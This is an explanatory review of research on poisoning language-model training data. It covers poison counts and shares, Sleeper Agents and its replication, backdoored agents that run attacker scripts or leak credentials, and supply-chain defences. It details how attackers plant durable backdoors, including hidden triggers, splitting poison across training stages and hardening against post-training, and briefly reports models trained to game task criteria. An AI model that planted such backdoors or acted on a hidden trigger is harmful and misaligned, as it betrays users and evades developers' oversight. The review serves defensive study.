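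The same threshold helps explain the results of Syros and colleagues. In unfamiliar code repositories, their attack failed with about 240 poisoned examples, sometimes worked with 600 and usually worked with 1,200 (counts converted from ratios). The attack's success may therefore depend on the number of poisoned examples as much as on their share of the training data.

Simpler backdoors need far fewer poisoned examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of about 50 for getting Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters to answer harmful requests, using datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

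| Fine-tuning experiment | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples needed | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Answering harmful requests | About 50 | 1,000 to 10,000 examples in all |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Switching to German | 50 to 90 | 1,000 to 100,000 examples in all |
| Boisvert and colleagues, customer service | Leaking private data | 80 to 100 | About 4,000 examples in all |
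| Boisvert and colleagues, web browsing | Leaking private data | 225 to 454 | About 45,000 examples in all |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Secretly uploading credentials | 750 to 1,000 | 795 to 3,181 clean examples |

So "near-constant" means that, for a given behaviour and training recipe, adding clean data barely changes the number of poisoned examples needed. That number can still differ between behaviours and recipes. The table mixes different models and recipes, so it can't show that complexity alone causes the increase.

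In pretraining the gap may be much wider. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) used up to 100 million poisoned tokens to make an agent run an attacker's command, and 250 poisoned documents never worked at any model size tested. The paper measured success after full post-training, which is a harder test than the one used for the gibberish backdoor, so the behaviour's complexity may not be the only reason for the gap.

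### Behaviour that ordinary data contradicts

Most of these backdoors use a trigger that never appears in the clean data. This probably explains much of the count rule, and the example of the prankster's marmalade pages illustrates why.

Suppose he gets 250 of them into a corpus that also has 1,000 ordinary pages about lighthouses. Let *k* be the number of poisoned pages that contain the trigger and *m* the number of clean pages that contain it. A model that had learned the statistics of its data perfectly would bring up marmalade after a mention of lighthouses with a probability of about

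$$\frac{k}{k+m} = \frac{250}{250+1{,}000} = 20\%$$

If the developer collects 20 times as much data, *m* rises to 20,000 and the probability falls to about 1.2%. But if the trigger is a nonsense word that nobody else uses, *m* is zero however large the corpus is, and the probability stays at 100%. The result depends on the poison's share of the pages that contain the trigger, not its share of the whole corpus. This is a simplification, since real models generalise between similar contexts and need a minimum amount of poison before they learn anything from it.

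If this is roughly right, whether a model learns a behaviour with no trigger should depend on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples, because the clean data contains many examples that contradict the behaviour. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found this for a covert preference. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones planted the preference as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, and both mixes were 40% poisoned.

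Political and commercial slant probably belongs here too. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poison planted in public discussions to make models favour one entity over another. In a model with 65 million parameters, poison amounting to 0.001% of the tokens made the model choose the favoured entity more often, by 3.0 percentage points. The increase was 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%. Using 100 times as much poison therefore had only about six times the effect, with no sudden jump like the one in the gibberish experiments.

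False facts are even harder to plant. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of existing models on text that contradicted facts they had already learned. When 10% of the text was poisoned, the models preferred the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. The rate was 27% to 33% when half the text was poisoned, and it passed 55% only when at least 90% was poisoned.

Raising the share of poison in a dataset of fixed size also raises the count, so gradual increases like these are consistent with a rule based on share but don't prove it. *Phantom Transfer* separates the two better because it doubled the poisoned and clean data together, which changed the count but not the share. Still, these results are another reason not to apply the figure of 250 to the Pravda network's pages.

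An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to compete with the entire corpus. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of small models' pretraining data and measured how much their perplexity on clean text increased. The results roughly followed a power law,

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

where *Δ* is the relative increase in perplexity, *ε* is the poisoned share, and *C* and *a* are fitted constants. If the constants stayed the same, doing equal damage to a model trained on ten times as much text would take ten times as much poison. For Olmo 3's pretraining mix, even a 0.1% share would be about 5.9 billion tokens, which is bad news for projects like Poison Fountain. In fact both constants changed with model size and training time, so the law can't yet forecast the damage to a large model.

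### When dilution makes the poison stronger

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases where the poison did almost nothing until the researchers added clean data, although both rules suggest that clean data either weakens poison or has no effect on it.

Their main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's behavior from text unrelated to that behavior. A "teacher" copy of Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer only in German, wrote lists containing only numbers for prompts that included a particular user name. A fresh "student" copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that an ordinary copy of the model had written for other users. A new student fine-tuned on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the user name, and never when it did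 not.

Extra training doesn't explain this. A student that trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps never answered in German, and one that trained on 100,000 poisoned lists did so at most 4% of the time. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, students never answered in German when none or all of the lists were poisoned, and did so most often, about 59% of the time, when 30% were. A second set of runs with 30% poisoned lists gave about 37%, so the peak rate is uncertain.

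The effect also appeared without a teacher model. Fine-tuning Qwen on 600 outdated bird names made it adopt a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of answers that followed the trigger. Adding 20,000 examples with bird names still in use raised that rate to 71.9%. In a small image classifier, adding correctly labelled digits raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

The result closest to a safety problem was more modest. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of a model gaming the criterion for a task, each paired with an instruction to do so. Developers use such instructions to stop the bad behaviour from spreading to other situations. Under the same instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time before training and 6.7% after training on these examples alone. The rate was 15.7% when these examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest was normal.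 Under an ordinary instruction, the rate stayed at about 4.5%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data resolves an ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the task of continuing numbers and the user name always occur together, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with German. Training tends to attach German to the task, because the task is the more prominent feature and this takes a smaller change to the model. The habit then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, where nobody is asking for numbers. The clean lists show the same task without the German teacher, which leaves the user name as the explanation. The team expressed this in a simple regression model:

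$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

In this formula, *L* is the fraction of the teacher's habit that the student shows when the user name appears, rather than the training loss as before. The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are *n<sub>p</sub>* and *n<sub>c</sub>*, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent the pull back towards the original model. With the team's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500 for these constants, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give an *L* of about 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to 76%. Adding unrelated clean data instead, with *q* at 0, leaves it at 3%. This last result matches the experiments, in which replacing the clean lists with general instructions and answers produced no German.

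The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect and 500 were just enough. At 500, too much clean data weakened the attack again. Increasing the clean lists from 25,000 to 200,000 lowered the best rate in each run from between 10% and 24% to 2% or less. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the rate did not decline in this way, even with 400,000 clean ones.

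Pallakonda and colleagues found a related effect, that clean data helped hide the backdoor. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models leaked credentials in at most 2% of tests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 leaked that rarely. An attacker may therefore want the developer to add plenty of clean data of the same kind.

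Preference data may be an exception. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning less than about 5% of it failed to plant a general backdoor, even though that backdoor had a trigger. Preference data often trains a separate model that grades answers, and the assistant learns only from the grades, so the poison must corrupt the grades before it can affect the assistant.

### Larger models

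There is little evidence that larger models are safer from backdoors with a rare trigger, and some evidence that they are easier to poison. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a reliable backdoor required 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and at most 15 in one with 7 billion. Hu, Hu and colleagues' attack on agents was also more effective on larger models. This could help explain why the number of poisoned examples needed in pretraining stays constant as models and their datasets grow. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution from the extra clean data.

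The best evidence that size helps comes from poisoning that slants a model's output. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, poisoning shifted pretrained models of different sizes by similar amounts, but supervised fine-tuning removed more of the shift from the larger ones. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, still tiny by current standards, kept less than 15%.

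*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses how strong, or conspicuous, a trigger must be in a very simple classifier as the poisoned share of the data falls. If the model can't adapt its internal features to the data, the required strength grows with the inverse square root of the share. If it can, as modern networks do, the strength grows only with the inverse fourth root. In the gibberish experiments, the share fell about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest, so the trigger would need to be about 4.7 times as strong under the first rule and 2.2 times under the second. Yet the same trigger worked at every size. The theory therefore makes the constant count less surprising but does not fully explain it.

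Nobody has published a test of the count rule at frontier scale. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 23 times the size of the largest dataset Souly and colleagues used, and commercial developers probably use more. Souly and colleagues also used at most about 40 tokens per parameter, whereas training a 32-billion-parameter model on the whole Olmo 3 mix would use about 185. If the count stays constant only because larger models learn faster, a model trained on far more text for its size might be harder to poison.

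Backdoors fade under clean training, so if poisoned documents are far enough apart, a model may forget one before it reaches the next. With 250 documents spread evenly, the smallest model in the study had one about every 48 million tokens of training data and the largest had one about every billion, with no loss of effect. In the Olmo 3 mix, the gap would be about 24 billion tokens. The experiments so far don't show how large the gap must be for forgetting to matter. Until someone finds out, a developer should assume that a larger corpus offers little protection against a simple backdoor with a rare trigger. It probably offers more against slant and general damage, provided the people planting the material don't increase their output just as quickly.

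## Whether planted behaviour survives later training

Most poisoned web pages would reach a model during pretraining. Developers then post-train it on more carefully chosen data, and they often trust this step to correct whatever the model learned from the web. If they are right, outsiders' ability to plant pages in a pretraining corpus matters much less.

There are good reasons to hope that post-training removes planted behaviour. It shapes most of what users notice about an assistant, including which requests it refuses, and it comes last, so it can overwrite earlier behaviour. Its datasets are also small enough for people to check, at least in samples. Souly and colleagues found that clean pretraining alone slowly weakens a backdoor, and they acknowledge that they never showed an attack surviving realistic post-training. In the propaganda experiments, supervised fine-tuning removed most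 of the planted slant from the larger models. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor meant to make the model answer harmful requests, and ordinary safety training overwrote it.

### *Sleeper Agents* and its replication

The best-known evidence that planted behaviour can survive later training is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They fine-tuned backdoors into Claude models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave the next, with up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities. Others repeated a hostile sentence when the prompt contained a fixed marker.

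The team tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalises it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Prompts that only resembled the trigger no longer set off the bad behaviour, so the model looked safer to a tester who didn't know the exact trigger.

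Zhang and colleagues object that this attacker had unusual access. The attacker planted the backdoors by fine-tuning the model on large amounts of malicious data between pretraining and safety training, and it is unclear whether a real attacker could access the model at that stage.

Other researchers also struggled to build backdoors as durable as the original ones. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a team's 2026 attempt to copy the original set-up closely, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and the hostile-sentence backdoor. The team built five models that always produced the sentence when triggered, then fine-tuned each on clean data, either ordinary helpful answers or helpful answers written in pirate speech.

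Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five models and failed on the other four. Training on pirate speech worked on all three 70-billion-parameter models and mostly worked on one of the two smaller ones. With every method the team tried, the other small model lost its backdoor only when the training also did unacceptable damage to its abilities. Whether a backdoor survived depended on details that a developer who inherits a model would not know, such as the optimiser (the algorithm that turns each batch of data into changes to the weights) used to plant it. One of these details had the opposite effect to the one it had in *Sleeper Agents*.

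The backdoor came back when the team trained the pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early in training and returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested the model in between would have found no backdoor.

*Sleeper Agents* therefore shows that backdoors can survive safety training, but the replication makes it hard to say how often they do. A developer who plants one test backdoor and sees training remove it has learned little about whether a different one would survive.

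### A pretraining backdoor in a finished agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) avoids the objection about access, because its attacker can only add documents to the pretraining corpus. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned in the main experiments. They then post-trained each model on clean data to be an agent that works by typing commands, using supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers about safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. The planted action was to download and run a script from the attacker's server, which the attacker could rewrite at any time without altering the model again.

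The team tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was a family of ordinary-looking file paths that could appear in a user's own request, so the attacker wouldn't need to do anything after the model's release. The tests used paths that did not appear in the poisoned documents.

These are the average success rates at the end of post-training, with the range across three training runs in brackets:

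| Model size | File path, 32 attempts | File path, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

The columns for 32 attempts need some explanation. The team gave the agent each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the planted command appeared at least once. If the command has probability *q* of appearing on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one appearance is

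$$P = 1-(1-q)^{32}$$

For a behaviour with an 8% chance per try, this is

$$1-0.92^{32} \approx 93\%$$

So a rate of about 93% could come from a backdoor that works on only one try in twelve. This backdoor was much more reliable, with the largest model running the command on about half of single tries. The measure makes sense for an attacker because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and one success is enough. But the 92.7% isn't comparable with success rates from experiments that tried each prompt once.

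Some prompts were also far more vulnerable than others. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of producing the command on each try, about 44% of prompts would have produced it within 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. A tester would therefore probably learn more from trying many different prompts than from repeating a few.

Capability tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, they chose exactly the right command 11.5% of the time, and the clean model did so 11.9% of the time. On similar tasks without the trigger, post-trained models produced the planted command in at most 0.06% of tries.

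Post-training made the backdoor more visible. With the file-path trigger, the largest models had an average success rate of 30.2% after pretraining, and a single run accounted for most of that. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average to 92.0%. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model already had the knowledge but could not use it until clean training taught it the conversation format in which the agent works. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed the rate by less than two percentage points.

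These figures come from the more durable of two poison designs. The other design reached only 3.2% with the same trigger and model size, so clean post-training suppressed some pretraining attacks. The figures also come from a large dose of poison. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts.

Because success rose with model size, the team expects frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. That is a long extrapolation from 4 billion parameters, and results varied a lot between runs. In one extra run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a smaller corpus, with about a tenth as many poisoned documents, reached 20.8% with the rare string, more than twice the best of the three main runs at that size.

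### When preference training switches a backdoor off

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They poisoned the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) so that the models would answer harmful requests when the prompt contained the trigger. The fine-tuning data included 4,500 examples of harmful requests, normally paired with refusals. Poisoning 2% of these, or 90 examples, gave the attack a success rate above 90%.

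The team then trained the models on clean preference data in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the pairs of answers. The older method trains a reward model on the pairs, then uses it to grade the assistant's answers during reinforcement learning. The team used an algorithm called PPO for this step. Both methods brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero at every model size.

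This protection depended on clean preference data. With DPO, the success rate on the smallest Qwen model was 92.8% when 1.5% of the preference pairs were poisoned and the fine-tuning data was clean. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the pairs raised it to 100%. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed amount of poison across stages works better than putting it all in one. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, so equal totals don't mean equal numbers of poisoned examples. The split also mattered, since poisoning 2% of the refusal examples and 0.5% of the pairs gave only 60.8%.

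The PPO results are more worrying for developers who test each dataset separately, because they could approve both and still end up with a compromised model. Poisoning either 5% of the preference pairs or the fine-tuning data alone had almost no effect, but poisoning both worked on the larger models, though not on the smallest Qwen model. An attacker would need access to both datasets, which is hard to get, although a vendor who supplies answers and preference pairs to the same laboratory might have it.

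Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. The combined attacks don't really establish this, because their preference data was poisoned, so the model never went through clean preference training. In a better test, the team poisoned fine-tuning, ran clean DPO, and then used a poisoned reward model, and the backdoor did not come back. A backdoor planted during DPO, however, did persist through the next stage. The return of the hostile sentence after pirate training shows that a behaviour can be suppressed without being removed, but it isn't clear that this happened here.

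### What could account for the difference

Model size can't explain why one backdoor survived and the other didn't, because both teams used Qwen3 designs with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors were more likely to persist in large models, but the most persistent backdoor in the replication was in one of the small models.

The stage of training at which the attacker plants the backdoor is a more plausible explanation. A model learns a pretraining backdoor together with most of what it knows about the world, so a few thousand preference pairs may not be enough to remove it. But some results don't fit this explanation. The harmful-request backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted in pretraining did not survive, and Boisvert and colleagues' agents kept backdoors planted during fine-tuning even after further training on thousands of clean examples.

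The amount of poison also varied widely. Hu and colleagues used about 100 million poisoned tokens, while Sanderson and colleagues poisoned at most 180 fine-tuning examples in the tests with clean DPO. In the *Sleeper Agents* replication, backdoors generally lasted better when the team had spent longer planting them. A backdoor that works every time before post-training may therefore still be easy to remove, so its initial success rate is a poor guide to how long it will last.

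The best-supported explanation is that later training removes a planted behaviour when it covers the situation in which the behaviour appears. Zhang and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison. They planted each of four behaviours in models of the same sizes, from 600 million to 7 billion parameters, with the same poisoned share (0.1%) and the same post-training. Post-training taught the models to refuse harmful requests, and the backdoor for answering such requests left no measurable increase in unsafe answers. The post-training did not specifically discourage gibberish, repeating the user's prompt or favouring one product over another, and all three behaviours measurably persisted. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts. However, the trigger for harmful answers often made the models write incoherently, so they may have been too weak to show the planted behaviour properly.

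The preference data also fits this explanation. Hu and colleagues and Sanderson and colleagues both took their data from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset that includes comparisons of answers to harmful requests. Sanderson's backdoor concerned such requests and disappeared, while the success rate of Hu's, which concerned terminal commands, fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%.

Coverage can't fully explain whether a backdoor survives, though. Nearly half of the supervised fine-tuning examples in the Hu experiment were command-line tasks with correct answers, and the backdoor still survived. Perhaps training has to cover something close to the trigger as well as the general kind of task. A developer can't easily arrange that without knowing the trigger.

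This is probably also why reinforcement learning does so little to remove backdoors. It penalises only what the model does during training, and if the trigger never appears, the model never takes the planted action. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this order of training on coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The attacker supplied a model that leaked a file of credentials in every triggered test, and the developer then trained it on clean data. Supervised fine-tuning cut the leak rate to 8%, 20% and 7%, respectively, and after reinforcement learning the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. None of the models leaked the file in 100 tests without the trigger.

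In another test, with the trigger placed early in the task, reinforcement learning appeared to double the largest model's success rate, from 6% to 12%, but the test used only 100 prompts, so the increase could be chance. A version of the 7-billion-parameter model that the team had prepared to resist later training kept a 74% success rate after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. Estimates based on ordinary backdoors therefore probably underestimate how well a backdoor would survive if the attacker expected post-training.

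Defenders can also train a model specifically to remove a backdoor. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a method for doing this without knowing the attacker's trigger, using an agent with 8 billion parameters. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping to remove both backdoors. Across 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original ones. Some of the others survived at full or reduced strength, and in some cases the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's planted action. After the model was trained to ignore the known trigger, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

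The attacker's backdoor never survived the first step intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations or two languages. This further supports the coverage explanation and suggests that a defender might do better by training against many types of trigger at once. An attacker can respond by planting several backdoors. When the models contained two to four, the first step erased only about 36% of them. Huang and colleagues also looked inside a model that had stopped misbehaving and found traces of the original trigger's representation, which a backdoor scanner might detect. They tested only one model and one set of agent tasks.

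For now, curated post-training seems to protect reasonably well against behaviour that developers already train against, such as answering harmful requests, provided the curated data is clean. It protects much less well against an action that nobody thought to cover. Midtraining might help, since it exposes the model to far more data than post-training does. Olmo 3's midtraining mix was as large as the entire pretraining corpus in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, which left midtraining out. They say it is unknown whether poison would persist differently through that stage.

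## The view that sources must be secured first

Post-training removes only some planted behaviour, so a developer is better off never training on poisoned data. Security agencies and software-security engineers mostly start from this view. They want a developer to know who supplied each dataset, to be able to prove that nobody has changed it since, and to keep the records needed to trace and remove a bad source. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) summarises this advice as "Know Your Supplier".

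Two failures in ordinary software explain much of this thinking. In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software, which gave them a way into thousands of companies and the American government. The second failure, Log4Shell, was an accidental flaw in a small library called Log4j. Companies had trouble finding and replacing every copy because the library was as many as twelve layers deep inside other programs. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes both cases and explains how Google is extending its software protections to AI. It argues that training data, like software, needs protection against tampering and a reliable list of what went into each model.

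A computer can do most of this checking without anyone judging the data's content, which is a large advantage when a corpus has billions of documents.

### Hashes and signatures

A *cryptographic hash* is a short number that a program calculates from a file. The usual method, SHA-256, gives one of 2<sup>256</sup> possible numbers, and changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A supplier can therefore publish the hash *h* of a file *x*, and anyone who later downloads a copy *x′* can accept it only if

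$$H(x') = h$$

where *H* is the hash function. This shows that the copy matches the published number, but an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash beside it too.

A *digital signature* solves that problem. The supplier keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. It uses the secret key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. An attacker who changes the file can't produce a valid signature without stealing the secret key.

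The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which six American and allied agencies wrote, recommends that suppliers sign the original data and that whoever revises it signs the revision. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that the sharing site Hugging Face lets developers sign the models they upload, but that developers rarely do, probably because managing keys is tedious and signing slows the upload. They recommend Sigstore, a free service whose keys expire shortly after use, so that nobody has to guard them for years.

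### A photograph of a lighthouse

Suppose a dataset maker compiles a list of web images that includes a photograph of a lighthouse from a local history society's website. The list gives the photograph's address, caption and hash. A year later, a developer downloads the photograph and checks it against the hash. The result depends on what happened both before and after the maker computed the hash.

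| Event | Does the hash match? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the picture | Yes | The developer keeps a good picture |
| The society's domain lapses, and a prankster buys it and substitutes a jar of marmalade | No | The developer rejects the poison |
| The society uploads a sharper copy of the same photograph | No | The developer rejects a good picture |
| The prankster makes the swap before the maker computes the hash | Yes | The developer keeps the poison |
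| The prankster breaks into the list and changes only the caption | Yes | The developer keeps a false caption, unless the maker also signed the whole list |

Harmless changes are very common. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical", which demonstrated the expired-domain attack, compared a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M, a list of 3.3 million captioned images, with a new download from 2023. Of the 2.9 million images still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the others. A strict hash check would have thrown away 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available.

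If an attacker had replaced 330 of the original images (0.01%), the check would reject all of them, but it would also reject about 5,450 harmless images for each poisoned one. A failed check is therefore very weak evidence of an attack, and a developer who wants a large dataset has a reason to turn the check off.

A *perceptual hash* is less strict, because it gives similar numbers for pictures that look alike. But an attacker can design a poisoned picture to have nearly the same perceptual hash as the original. Perceptual hashes also miss many duplicates. *Dataset Collections* (2026) used them to look for copies of the same scans in different collections of 3D medical images. Among the pairs that people checked, 99% of those the method had flagged were duplicates, but so were 974 of the 4,000 it had not flagged. The paper adds that a match shows only that two collections overlap, not which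 one copied the other or what anyone did to the images in between, so it calls for explicit records.

The most serious gap in the table is that a hash can't reveal whether a picture was already bad when the maker computed the hash. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber-security agency, acknowledges that hashes and signatures don't cover changes made before publication. The best time to compute a hash is therefore right after someone has checked and approved the picture. Makers of large datasets often can't do this because nobody looks at most of the pictures, and hashing an unchecked picture only guarantees that everyone gets the same picture, whether it is good or bad.

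Hashes do no good if nobody publishes or checks them. When the same researchers first surveyed ten image datasets, only two came with cryptographic hashes. For each of those two, they looked at the six most popular download scripts and found just one that checked the hashes. This has improved since, at least for images.

### Records of what happened next

Developers rarely train on a dataset as it arrives. The Olmo 3 team, for instance, filtered its web pages, removed duplicates and then scored the rest for quality. Each step produces new files with new hashes, so the supplier's signature does not apply to them.

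A signed processing record is meant to link these steps. For each step, the system records and signs the hash of the input data, the program and settings used, and the hash of the output data. If an employee added 250 poisoned pages to the corpus after the team had removed duplicates but before it scored the pages for quality, the hash of the data entering the scoring step would not match the hash of the data that left the previous step, and an auditor could find the mismatch without reading the pages.

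The record offers little protection if the same employee can rewrite it. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider a record useful only if a trusted system creates it automatically, in isolation from the people running the job. The NSA and its partners recommend a ledger that people can add to but not edit. They also want developers to check the ledger's certificate at the start of each training run, and to stop the run and audit the data if the check fails.

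This is harder for AI than for ordinary software. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe training as a series of improvised steps spread over several systems, and they found it difficult to add record-keeping to existing workflows. One option is to build record-keeping into the programs that load data, but these may not cover every way of reading a file. Another is to search the storage system's logs, which capture everything but are hard to match to particular datasets. The cleanest option is to run each job in a sealed environment that can open only the files on its list, but the organisation has to make everyone use it.

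A model's training data depends on how heavily developers draw on each source as well as on the files themselves, and hashes can verify only the files. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) gives the example of a mix with 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Someone who raised the forums' share to 10% would double the model's exposure to any poisoned forum post, and every file would still pass its hash check. The coalition, an industry group, therefore wants developers to protect the record of the mix as well.

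Google had not decided how detailed such records should be. A developer could record only the address of each dataset, or could encode every document so that someone could later check whether a particular page was in the training data. Encoding every document would take fairly little storage. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so hashes for all 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix would total about 124 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

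The developer wouldn't even have to publish them all. In a structure called a Merkle tree, a program hashes the document hashes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. The developer publishes that one. To prove later that a certain page was in the mix, it reveals the other hash at each level, which takes

$$\log_2(3.87 \times 10^{9}) \approx 32$$

hashes, or about one kilobyte. The weakness is the same as with the photograph. A copy of the page with one extra space has a different hash, so the proof works only for exact text.

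### Bills of materials

A *bill of materials* is a structured list of the datasets, models and software that went into a system. Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish it from a signed processing record, which also covers how those components were combined and is harder to falsify.

The two main formats were both first developed for software. CycloneDX, from OWASP, has a machine learning version that lets developers list a dataset with its contents, its sensitivity, and the people or organisations that own and look after it. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, has dataset fields for collection and preprocessing methods, size, intended use, known biases, and whether the data contains sensitive personal information. Both formats can also record hashes.

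Such a list is most useful after someone discovers a problem. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company with complete lists can search them for the dataset's name and find every affected model in minutes. But suppliers fill in the fields themselves, and a standard format doesn't stop a dishonest supplier from lying. In 2024, Google's engineers were not convinced that AI needed its own bill of materials. They thought signed processing records could carry the supply-chain information and that the rest usually appeared in a model's public documentation, though they said they might change their minds.

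### Quarantine

The checks so far concern data that a developer has already decided to accept, whereas quarantine delays that decision until the data has been tested. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to put outside data on isolated machines first, scan it automatically, and move it to internal systems only after it meets a basic security standard. A developer who followed both this advice and the NSA's would verify the supplier's signature, test the data in isolation, sign the version that passed, and then store it where nobody can edit it.

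Isolation protects well against files that attack the computer that opens them, but it is less clear how much it helps against poisoning. The directorate lists poisoning among the things to scan for but names no scan that can find it, and the guardrail models in the agent experiments missed nearly all of the directly poisoned examples.

Waiting can help when other people will correct the data, as Wikipedia's volunteers do. The study of attacks on Wikipedia's snapshots estimated that editors reversed 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Holding each snapshot for a day and then applying the corrections would leave about a fifth as much vandalism.

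They also suggested copying the articles in random order, so that an attacker could not time an edit. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect roughly

$$1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 90\%$$

of articles against a single bad edit. The NSA and its partners recommend both measures. Neither does much for neglected articles or for edits that look correct to a human reader, and an attacker with several accounts could keep restoring the edit. For an ordinary web page there is nobody to make the corrections, so waiting achieves much less.

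### What the guidance asks for

Government advice on training data became more demanding between 2025 and 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (October 2025) told organisations to prefer reputable sources, verify hashes and signatures, and review and clean the data. It described AI bills of materials as still emerging.

The revised version of March 2026 tells organisations to require them. It also adds the advice on quarantine, and asks organisations to investigate how their vendors handle data and to make suppliers report security incidents. The directorate's summary of changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists the agencies that signed the new version, which come from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The NSA's copy is dated 13 March. TechInformed's *NSA and allies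 issue AI supply chain risk guidance* notes that the document refers readers to the CycloneDX format for machine learning.

One revision instead made a claim less specific. The October version cited research that about 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning. The March version changed this to "several organisations", which seems wise given how little evidence there is of successful attacks.

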